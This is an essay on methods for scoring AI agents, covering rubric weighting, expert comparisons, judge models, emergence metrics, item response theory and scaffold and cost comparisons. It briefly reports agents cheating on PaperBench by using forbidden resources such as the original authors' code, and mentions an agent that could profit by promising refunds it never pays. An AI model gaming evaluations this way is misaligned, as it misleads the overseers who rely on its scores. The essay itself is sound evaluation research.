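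The grader follows a rubric, a written list of criteria arranged as a tree. At the top is a requirement such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. This branches into the separate contributions, then into finer requirements, until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. Each of these final requirements concerns whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. The 20 papers have 8,316 final requirements in total, each scored 1 or 0. Every higher requirement's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

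One of each paper's authors helped write its rubric, which took several weeks. The weights reflect how important each requirement is, not how hard it is to meet. The agent never sees the rubric, so it has to infer from the paper what matters.

The best agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. This average estimates the expected weighted share of requirements that the agent meets on one of these papers, so an agent could score 21% without fully reproducing any paper. On three of the papers, people who had or were working towards doctorates in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 reached 26.6%. The human figure is the best of three attempts, so it overstates the expected score of a single attempt by one person.

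### Weights that reverse the order

Checkpoint scores on automatically checked tasks also need weights, but people are more likely to disagree about the weights for an open-ended task, because the designer has to decide what the result is for. Suppose two agents each write a report on whether a hospital should buy a new scanner. The rubric has two branches, evidence and advice.

| Requirement | Weight within its branch | Agent A | Agent B |
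|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: covers the main trials | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Evidence: covers the smaller trials | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Evidence: explains the trials' limitations | 0.2 | yes | no |
| Advice: recommends an option | 0.6 | no | yes |
| Advice: estimates the cost | 0.4 | yes | yes |

Agent A scores 1 for evidence and 0.4 for advice. Agent B scores 0.5 for evidence and 1 for advice. If evidence counts for 60% of the total and advice for 40%, A gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76 and B gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70. If evidence counts for 40%, A gets 0.64 and B gets 0.80. A scores higher than B only when evidence counts for more than about 55%.

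A committee of doctors who intend to make up their own minds could reasonably choose the first set of weights, and a manager who has to decide quickly could choose the second. Publishing the scores for the two branches separately would let readers apply their own weights.

Averaging also lets strengths make up for faults that should disqualify the work. A report that invents a clinical trial may fail only one requirement out of fifty. Designers can prevent this by making some requirements compulsory, so that failing any of them gives a score of 0. Starace and colleagues applied such a rule to cheating, and set the score to 0 in 10 of 646 runs because the agent had used forbidden resources, such as the original authors' code.

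### Comparison with a professional

A rubric works only if its writers can foresee what a good result will contain. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) avoids this problem by showing experts finished work and asking which piece is better. OpenAI's benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on the real work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average and might require a legal document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

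The published results cover 220 of the tasks. Experts in the relevant occupation received the request and reference files and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with a human professional's work. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest share of the seven models. Claude did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy.

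The comparison was only partly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style, so experts may have recognized OpenAI's models by their dashes or Claude by its use of the first person. Grok's outputs sometimes included its name.

The 47.6% figure estimates the probability that an expert would rate one of the model's attempts at least as highly as one particular professional's, not the share of the work that the model could do. Suppose a lawyer drafts an excellent contract, and an agent drafts a slightly worse one that the client would happily sign. If this happens on every task, the agent completes 100% of the tasks but has a win rate of 0%. If instead both contracts omit a clause that the client needs, but the agent's is easier to read, the agent wins even though the client can't use either contract.

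The win rate also depends on how skilled the human professionals are. If OpenAI replaced them with better ones, every model's win rate would fall, even though the models would be no worse at the work. A narrow loss also counts the same as a disastrous one. An agent that wins 60% of comparisons and produces unusable work in the rest would score higher than one that wins 40% and always produces usable work, but most employers would want the second.

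The rate of wins and ties that would mean equality with the professional depends on how common ties are. If a share t of comparisons are ties and an equally good agent wins half of the others, its rate is t + (1 − t)/2, or (1 + t)/2. This is 50% with no ties and 60% with 20% ties. A rate of 47.6% including ties is therefore below parity however common ties are.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that each request in the benchmark comes with all the necessary context, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. The models did worse when the instructions left out context. They also note that the tasks exclude work that depends on talking to other people or using a company's own software.

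### A client's standard

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) test whether an agent's work is good enough to pay for. Their 240 projects come from freelance work in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis, and took the original freelancers about 29 hours on average. Human evaluators look at the client's brief, the freelancer's finished work and the agent's version, then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as commissioned work.

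The share of accepted projects is an ordinary success rate, with a person's judgement in place of an automatic check. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%).

This result came in the same month as GDPval's 47.6%, but the standard of judgement can explain at most part of the difference. The projects were also several times as long, and many required video or three-dimensional design, while GDPval mostly asked for documents and other self-contained files. GDPval also tested different agents. To isolate the effect of the standard, the same experts would have to judge both whether each deliverable is better than the professional's and whether a client would accept it.

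A real client who is nearly satisfied usually asks for changes, so counting only whether evaluators accept the first version may understate how often an agent could eventually satisfy a client. Evaluators who don't have to pay for or use the work may also be stricter or more lenient than a client who does.

### Money

Some open-ended tasks have a result that can be counted. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock. Each step is simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorates over a long run.

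The agents started with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended at $476. The average estimates the expected net worth in that simulated market, not a probability. An agent that makes $10,000 in one run out of five and nothing in the others averages $2,000. Ranked by average, it would beat an agent that makes $1,900 every time, although someone with a single vending machine would probably prefer the steady one.

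Scoring an agent by its final balance removes the need to choose weights, because a late delivery and a badly chosen price both reduce the same balance, but the simulated market then sets the weights. An agent that promises customers refunds and never pays them will finish richer unless the simulation penalizes this, and costs that would arrive after the last day don't count. A longer run reduces the second problem. Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year, according to *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark. *AutoVend* also notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed, which is why some newer business benchmarks track separate skills or trace profits and losses back to individual actions.

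The table summarizes what each average means. The scores are from 2025, and models have improved too much since then for these scores to show how well current agents perform.

| Benchmark | Score for one attempt | Best average in the original study |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Weighted share of requirements met | 21.0% |
| GDPval | 1 if an expert rates the work at least as highly as a professional's | 47.6% |
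| Remote Labor Index | 1 if evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the work | 2.5% |
| Vending-Bench | Net worth at the end of the simulation | $2,218 |

### Language models as judges

Expert grading is slow. Starace and colleagues found that an expert took tens of hours to grade one attempt to reproduce a paper. In GDPval, experts make nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, and each comparison takes over an hour, so grading one model takes about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work.

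A judge model, a language model that acts as the grader, costs far less than an expert. For each requirement in the rubric, PaperBench's judge reads the paper, the full rubric and the ten files it ranks as most relevant, then grades whether the agent met that requirement. With o3-mini as the judge, grading cost about $66 per submission. An expert who charged $100 an hour and took 30 hours would cost $3,000.

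Because judge models cost little, researchers can grade many runs per task, which reduces run-to-run noise in the average score, and regrade every old submission after correcting a rubric. A judge model can also apply the same instructions to every agent, whereas the members of an expert panel change over time and get tired.

Researchers test a judge model by comparing its marks with those experts gave the same work. Starace and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's passes that the experts also passed with the share of the experts' passes that the judge also passed. Their judge scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the same judge running GPT-4o and 0.49 for random guessing. They consider their judge a reasonable stand-in for a human.

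A judge with an F1 of 0.83 can still considerably distort comparisons between agents. If it passes 17% of unmet requirements and fails 17% of met ones, a real gap of 40 points between two agents shrinks to about 26. An automatic grader with the same error rates would shrink the gap by the same amount.

Simple agreement can be even more misleading when nearly all the work is bad. If two graders each accept 5% of projects at random, they will agree 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the time without looking at anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

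κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A judge that agreed with an expert on 92% of these projects would have a kappa of only 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Experts also disagree with each other, so nobody should expect a judge to match them perfectly. In GDPval, two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and an automatic grader agreed with experts on 66%. The five-point difference understates how much worse the grader is. Suppose every comparison has a better answer and each expert picks it with probability q, independently of the other. They agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.71 when q is about 0.82. To agree with such an expert 66% of the time, the grader has to pick the better answer about 75% of the time, so it makes roughly 25 mistakes per hundred comparisons, compared with the expert's 18. These figures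 are rough because the calculation ignores ties and assumes that all comparisons are equally hard. GDPval still recommends human experts.

### Biases that repetition won't remove

Judge models have several documented biases. They may favour the answer they see first, the longer answer, or an answer written by the same model or a related one. Showing each pair in both orders is an easy way to deal with order bias. Length bias is harder to correct, because a longer report may contain more of what the reader needs. For bias towards the same or a related model, researchers can check the results with a judge from another developer, as Prasad and colleagues did in their study of shortcuts.

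A judge model can agree closely with experts and still have these problems. Cooper and colleagues warn that in their dataset, critiques written by language models are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques the researchers wrote are almost always strong. They suspect that a judge could do well by recognizing the writing style, without following the arguments. Such a judge would look accurate until an agent learned to write bad arguments in the researchers' style.

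A judge model's consistency is less of an advantage than it appears. Ten experts' biases partly cancel out if they differ, but asking the same judge model ten times mostly repeats the same bias. A constant bias does little harm to a comparison between two agents if it affects both equally. But a bias towards long answers favours an agent that writes twice as much as the other.

Judge models seem most useful when they grade narrow requirements that anybody could check given enough time, and experts regrade a random sample. They are much less convincing as the sole judge of whether a report is insightful, because their bias may be as large as the differences the benchmark is supposed to measure.

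### When the agent is better than its judge

A judge doesn't always need to be as capable as the agent. Checking whether a log file contains an experiment's results is far easier than designing and running the experiment, which is one reason to divide a task into small requirements.

There is no such shortcut for deciding whether an argument is sound. One argument in Cooper and colleagues' dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique's objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is mistaken because that premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim enters through the second premise, which guarantees that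 her moral beliefs are true. Three human raters gave the critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness.

A judge that made this mistake would mark down an agent that avoided it. Suppose 70% of a moderately able agent's work is good, and the judge misgrades 10% of the good work and 10% of the bad. The agent scores 66%. A stronger agent produces good work 85% of the time, but its reasoning is less familiar and its mistakes are subtler, so the judge misgrades 30% of its good work and 30% of its bad. The stronger agent scores 64% and ranks below the weaker one.

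These error rates are invented, but they show why checking a judge once isn't enough. If a judge agrees with experts about weak agents' work, that is little evidence that it can grade stronger agents' work accurately. Researchers have to repeat the check as agents improve, and eventually there may be no experts who are better than the agents. Human experts could then make the same kind of error as the judge model in this example.

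### METR's judgement tasks

In November 2026, METR added two tasks that require judgement to its measurements of abilities relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring the arguments.

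The models made progress despite the first result. METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This is consistent with the verdict that nothing was useful only if the bar is lower than usefulness to METR. A binary score for usefulness would have given every model 0 and hidden a year of improvement, as binary scores did on the longest tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

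METR's staff are well placed to judge, since they are experts on evaluations and would be the ones using them. But how badly a model has done if it produces nothing useful depends on how often human proposals would pass. If the staff would call one human proposal in ten useful, an equally good model would have a 35% chance of producing ten useless designs in a row. The staff's judgement also reflects what METR needs, and another organisation might find some of the designs useful.

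The philosophical task is almost certainly the dataset by Cooper and colleagues, since METR used it in September to test Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. It contains 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Human raters marked each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. Models mark the critiques on the same scales, and their score depends on how closely their marks match a human's.

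There are two ways to calculate the score. One counts how often the model puts two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, and gives more weight to pairs that the human rated very differently. The other adds up the differences in marks. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the formula for the second:

loss = 0.5|Δoverall| + 0.2|Δ(centrality × strength)| + 0.1|Δclarity| + 0.1|Δcorrectness| + 0.05|Δdead weight| + 0.05|Δsingle issue|.

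Each Δ is the model's mark minus the human's. Centrality measures how important the attacked issue is to the position, and dead weight measures how much of the critique is irrelevant. The last scale measures whether the critique sticks to one issue. The loss ranges from 0, which is perfect agreement, to 1. If the human's clarity mark is below 0.5, only the overall and clarity marks count, with equal weight.

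On the Aunt Dahlia critique, Claude Opus 4's marks for strength and correctness alone add 0.28 to its loss. On the critique of approval voting, Oesterheld's marks would have a total loss of just 0.06 if scored against Cooper's. Humans don't score a perfect 0 either, so a fair comparison is between the models' losses and those of other human raters. The two examples aren't typical, since Cooper and colleagues present the first as one of the model's largest errors.

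How the researchers chose the critiques also affects the comparison. They had language models generate many critiques, then added to the dataset ones on which their best judge models disagreed and some that those judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly. This selection makes the dataset informative, but probably also harder for models than a random collection of arguments. It could explain part of the models' disadvantage, although newer models may not make the same mistakes as the ones the researchers used.

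The standard of correctness is mostly one person's opinion. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, while the next most active rater rated 211. The raters discussed large disagreements and could add revised marks, and Cooper rechecked her biggest disagreements with the strongest models, so the marks are more than first impressions. But a model that reasoned better than Cooper would lose points whenever it was right and she was wrong. This matters little while the models make elementary mistakes, but it will matter more as they improve.

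Both results bear on whether progress on automatically checked tasks extends to other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models on automatic feedback. It cautions that progress on other tasks may not have accelerated in the same way. In November, METR (2026) was similarly cautious, judging Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks".

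Newsroom America also describes OpenAI's finding that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems for an effect of verifiability, because the original tasks were also easier. The employees' tasks might have been just as hard for the models even if a program could have checked the answers.

Forecasts of AI progress can depend heavily on assumptions about the ability to tell whether a measured improvement has real value. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) includes this ability in its model of AI research. If this ability improves six times more slowly than the ability to predict which small experiments will work at scale, the model predicts AI that outperforms top experts in February 2029. If both improve at the same rate, the predicted date is June 2027. The slower rate is an assumption, and METR's results are too coarse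 to confirm or refute it.

Matt Putz, who co-wrote the METR report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Part of the difficulty is that raters' standards can change as models improve. Researchers who have seen a year of better proposals may expect more from the next one, so they could keep rating proposals "borderline above the bar" even as the proposals improve. METR could reduce this problem by mixing old and new proposals with some written by humans, and having staff score them without knowing which is which.

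## Comparing weak and strong models on the same tasks

An automatic check keeps the standard fixed, because researchers can apply the same test to last year's model and this year's. But the same tasks may be too hard for the older model and too easy for the newer one. If an agent fails every run, researchers can't tell from its 0% success rate how close it came (a floor effect), and if it succeeds every time, they can't tell how much harder the tasks could have been (a ceiling effect). Tasks that two agents both always solve, or both always fail, don't help researchers compare them.

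### From no successes to nothing but successes

Both effects appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, had three OpenAI models try to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

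According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike in earlier tests, its designers had not planted a way in. However, the task was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they had no login credentials and no internet connection. These conditions limit what the result implies about real companies, but they matter less when comparing the three models, which all faced the same network.

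The success rates don't show which of the two Astra models is better. They also don't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed, since an agent with a 78% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of 12 successes in a row. Time and cost are still informative. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

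No such comparison is possible for GPT-5.6 Sol because it never finished. It may have made no progress or come very close to finishing, and the institute notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

The gap between the models looks smaller on a more varied set of tasks. In tests by the security company Irregular, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any in the top tier, above hard, so that tier could not show a difference between them. Predicted difficulty was evidently a poor guide to how often these models succeed, which is a good reason to estimate difficulty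 from the results instead.

### How steady improvement becomes a jump

A binary score can make a gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a task has 50 independent steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in 0.5% of its runs (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it completes the task in 61% of them. In the table below, each model makes half as many errors per step as the one before.

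| Model | Reliability per step | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 95% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 28% |
| 4 | 98.75% | 53% |
| 5 | 99.375% | 73% |

Ten runs of each model would probably produce no successes from the first model, one or none from the second, and about five from the fourth, even though nothing unusual happened to the models in between.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about language models in general. Other researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones, at sizes nobody had predicted. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected the metrics. Suppose a correct answer consists of L tokens, such as the digits of a sum, and the model gets each token right with probability p. Then, roughly,

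probability that the whole answer is right = pᴸ

expected number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p).

As models grow, the probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly, and the number of wrong tokens falls smoothly. But for a long answer, the probability of getting every token right stays close to 0 over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models. When the same answers were scored by how many tokens would have to change to make each one correct, performance improved steadily with model size. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance on exact answers. This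 is easy to miss on a small test, because a model that is right 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, and found that more than 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two metrics that give each answer either full credit or none. Those metrics may also have been among the most widely used, which weakens this evidence. A more convincing test used Google's LaMDA models, whose answers were public. Their jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth.

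Scale can have to increase greatly before a score jumps. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) considers answers with k parts that must all be correct. If the error rate on each part falls in proportion to scale^(−α), where scale could be the model's size, reaching a given exact-match score takes about k^(1/α) times the scale needed for a one-part answer. For example, if quadrupling the scale halves the error rate, α is 0.5, and a ten-part answer needs about 100 times the scale of a one-part answer.

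### Jumps that remain under other metrics

Later experiments found jumps that a change of metric doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares scores on two multiple-choice exams with pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Scores rose sharply only after the loss fell below a certain threshold. The Brier score and the probability the model gave to the correct answer began to improve at the same threshold.

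Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggest an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained small models from hundreds of random starting points and tested them on sums with more digits than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models split into two clusters, one that had learned a general method of addition and one that hadn't. The split remained under a continuous measure of error, so it wasn't an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. But the share of models in the successful cluster rose gradually with size. A developer who trains only one model of each size may therefore see a real jump in performance, and the size at which it appears depends partly on chance.

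They found a similar split among 80 partly reset copies of a small language model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The copies in the weaker cluster failed to answer in the required format. The jump in scores was real, but it doesn't show that the better copies knew more about the exam's subjects.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sudden gains within single training runs when a model learns which earlier parts of the text to use for a task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps.

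An agent could also improve abruptly by learning to correct its own mistakes. If the first model in the table learned to notice and repair nine out of ten errors, its success rate would rise from 0.5% to 61%, although it would make as many errors as before. Something like this may have contributed to the result on Zero Energy. The institute observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. But success rates of 0%, 100% and 100% from three models are far too little data to distinguish a new way of working from a steady fall in errors.

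Even a jump that comes entirely from the metric can matter to a user if the metric matches what the user needs. Suppose a finished task is worth $100 to an employer, a failed attempt is worth nothing, and each attempt costs $20 to run and check. The employer would lose about $12 per attempt with the second model in the table, gain $8 with the third and gain $33 with the fourth. The third model would be the first worth using, although it improved no more than the one before it. The employer could have seen this point approaching much earlier by tracking the error rate per step.

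### Why ten points can mean different things

An agent that improves from 50% to 60% gains ten points, and so does one that improves from 89% to 99%. The first agent's failures fall by a fifth, while the second's fall from 11% to 1%. Statisticians often use log-odds to put such changes on a more comparable scale:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The first improvement raises the log-odds from 0 to 0.41, and the second raises them from 2.09 to 4.60, an increase about six times as large. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so the Zero Energy results can't be used to calculate the size of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer models.

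Item response theory, a set of methods long used for school and university exams, extends this idea by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. One standard version is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b),

where θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty on the same scale, and a measures how sharply success on the task depends on ability. An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The table compares two agents whose abilities are 0 and 1, with a equal to 1 for every task.

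| Task difficulty | Agent with ability 0 | Agent with ability 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.4 points |

The same difference in ability can produce a gap of 0.4 to 23 points, depending on the task. In this model, the information a run gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of solving the task. One run on a task the agent solves half the time therefore gives about as much information as 25 runs on a task it solves 1% of the time.

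Nobody knows the models' abilities or the tasks' difficulties in advance, so a program searches for the values that best fit the recorded successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian did this with 26 models on METR's software tasks. Their statistical model also allows for similar results across repeated runs of one model on one task, because some models do better or worse on particular tasks than their ability and the tasks' difficulty would predict.

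### Joining easy and hard benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the same formula to compare models evaluated on different benchmarks. It treats each benchmark as a single task, with the model's score in place of p.

Suppose a weak model scores 20% on an easy benchmark and a medium model scores 80%. On a hard benchmark, the medium model scores 10% and a strong model scores 60%. Nobody has tested the strong model on the easy benchmark or the weak model on the hard one. If a is 1 for both benchmarks, the medium model is 2.8 units above the weak one and the strong model is 2.6 units above the medium one. The strong model is therefore about 5.4 units above the weak one.

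The result depends on a. If a were 2 for the hard benchmark, the second gap would be only 1.3 units and the total 4.1. We can't tell which value of a is right from one middling model, so the index needs many models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

The units of Epoch AI's index have no fixed meaning. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then rescaled the index so that the same model scored 150. A model at 165 is therefore not 10% more capable than one at 150. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a drawback of combining many benchmarks, and contrast the index with METR's scale, which uses human working time.

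Even differences on the index depend on the assumption that every benchmark's scores follow the same S-shaped curve, up to a shift and a stretch. Broken tasks are one reason they might not. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, and a model's score rises from 90% to 94%. Its log-odds rise by 0.55, but its score on the solvable tasks has gone from 94.7% to 98.9%, a log-odds rise of 1.65. The formula would make progress seem to slow down when the model was only running out of solvable tasks.

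A single number also can't show that a model is better at one kind of work and worse at another, as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Glimmer were on retail and support requests. The index seems useful for following broad trends over several years, which is longer than any single benchmark would last. Results on tasks like the user's own are better evidence for choosing between two current models.

### A common scaffold or the best one for each model

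If every leaderboard entry pairs a different model with a different scaffold, no statistical method can separate the model's effect on the score from the scaffold's. Public leaderboards often come close to this. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) examined 101 agents from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard that used 23 scaffolds in total. About half of the agents were added in the three and a half months after the launch, and these used 17 types of scaffold that the original entries had not. A rise in the top score over that period could come from better models, better scaffolds or both.

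Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold by testing nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. On some benchmarks they compared a general-purpose scaffold with one designed for that kind of task. The specialized scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

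Using the same scaffold for every model can favour some models over others. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct, so testing every model with either scaffold would give one developer an advantage. Letting each model use its better scaffold avoids this, but then the result also depends on how much effort people have put into building a scaffold for each model.

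Comparing models in a common scaffold can be misleading. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project that collects evaluation results, lists Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard as 42.2% in CORE-Agent, the scaffold designed for that benchmark. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 51.1% in the same scaffold. The difference is only four of the 45 tasks, so it may be partly due to chance. But *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that, on a later version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve each task in at least one of the scaffolds tested.

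That 100% comes from choosing the best scaffold for each task after seeing the results. Like pass@k, it overstates what a single run in a single scaffold could achieve. Still, it suggests that CORE-Agent was lowering Claude Opus 4.5's score, and that the newer model could well score higher than the older one if each had a scaffold that suited it.

A company that has already built its product around one scaffold should compare models in that scaffold, even if some of them work badly in it. Someone who wants to know what the models can do should give each one the best scaffold available for it. The second comparison suits security tests better, because attackers can choose the scaffold that works best.

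### Equal tokens or equal money

Budgets raise a similar problem because token prices differ between models. When Kapoor and colleagues recorded prices in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10. A run with a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $22.50 with Claude and $2.25 with GPT-5, so with an equal amount of money, GPT-5 could use ten times as many tokens.

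Kapoor and colleagues looked for the models that offered the highest accuracy at a given budget. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of these models on three of eight benchmarks when they measured the budget in tokens, but on only one when they measured it in dollars. Buyers pay in dollars, but prices can change while the model stays the same. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. Anyone comparing models by cost needs to state the date of the prices.

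Ranking models by cost instead of success rate can reverse their order. The table shows the results that *Every Eval Ever* lists for three Claude models in CORE-Agent on the 45 tasks of CORE-Bench Hard, along with the cost per solved task, calculated from those results.

| Model | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | $412 | $17.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | $169 | $8.90 |
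| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 35.6% | $73 | $4.60 |

Claude Opus 4.1 has the highest success rate and the highest cost per solved task. The cost of each additional success is a better guide to which model to buy than either figure, because the cheapest model may never solve the harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved three more tasks than Sonnet 3.7 for an extra $96, or $32 each. Claude Opus 4.1 solved another four for an extra $243, or about $61 each. If failures do no harm, Sonnet 3.7 is the best choice when a solved task is worth less than $32, Claude Opus 4.5 when it is worth between $32 and $61, and Claude Opus 4.1 when it is worth more.

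Failed runs cost money too, so leaving them out makes unreliable agents look cheaper than they are. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which compares seven scaffolds on one software task, measures cost by the input tokens used in completed runs. By that measure, the Codex scaffold cost a third as much as the qwen-code scaffold, but a quarter of Codex's runs failed. If those failed runs used as many tokens as the completed ones, Codex used a third more tokens per completed task than the published figure.

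A larger budget also doesn't guarantee a better result. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher settings for how much a model reasons before it acts, and the higher setting produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 cases. Testing each model at only one budget could therefore put some models at a disadvantage. One remedy is to plot the score against the budget, as the AI Security Institute did for The Last Ones, an earlier simulated network, up to 100 million tokens per run.

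### Partial credit for weak models

The graph for The Last Ones shows how many of the 32 steps each model completed, averaged over ten runs, rather than success rates.

To see how well counting completed steps separates weak models, suppose the 32 steps come in a fixed order and a run ends at the first failure. If a model completes each step with probability r, it completes r(1 − r³²) / (1 − r) steps on average.

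| Reliability per step | Average steps completed | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

In ten runs each, the first two models would probably both have a success rate of 0, while their average step counts would be around 4 and 9. Partial credit helps distinguish the models, but the number of steps varies so much between runs that this difference would typically be only about 1.6 standard errors.

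However, a partial score doesn't show why a weak model stopped. A model that always gets stuck on the fifth step scores 4 whether or not it could have done the other 27. If a developer fixes that weakness, the model might finish the whole task or fail at the sixth step. Testers can find out by starting some runs at later steps. According to Thesis9, the institute plans something similar for the next version of Zero Energy, with some runs starting outside the network and others starting with a foothold inside it.

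Early steps may also require different abilities from later ones. If the first ten steps mostly involve gathering information, a model that is better at this will get a higher partial score than other models, even if it is no more likely to finish the task. Some partial credit requires hardly any ability, as WebShop's rule of buying the first search result showed.

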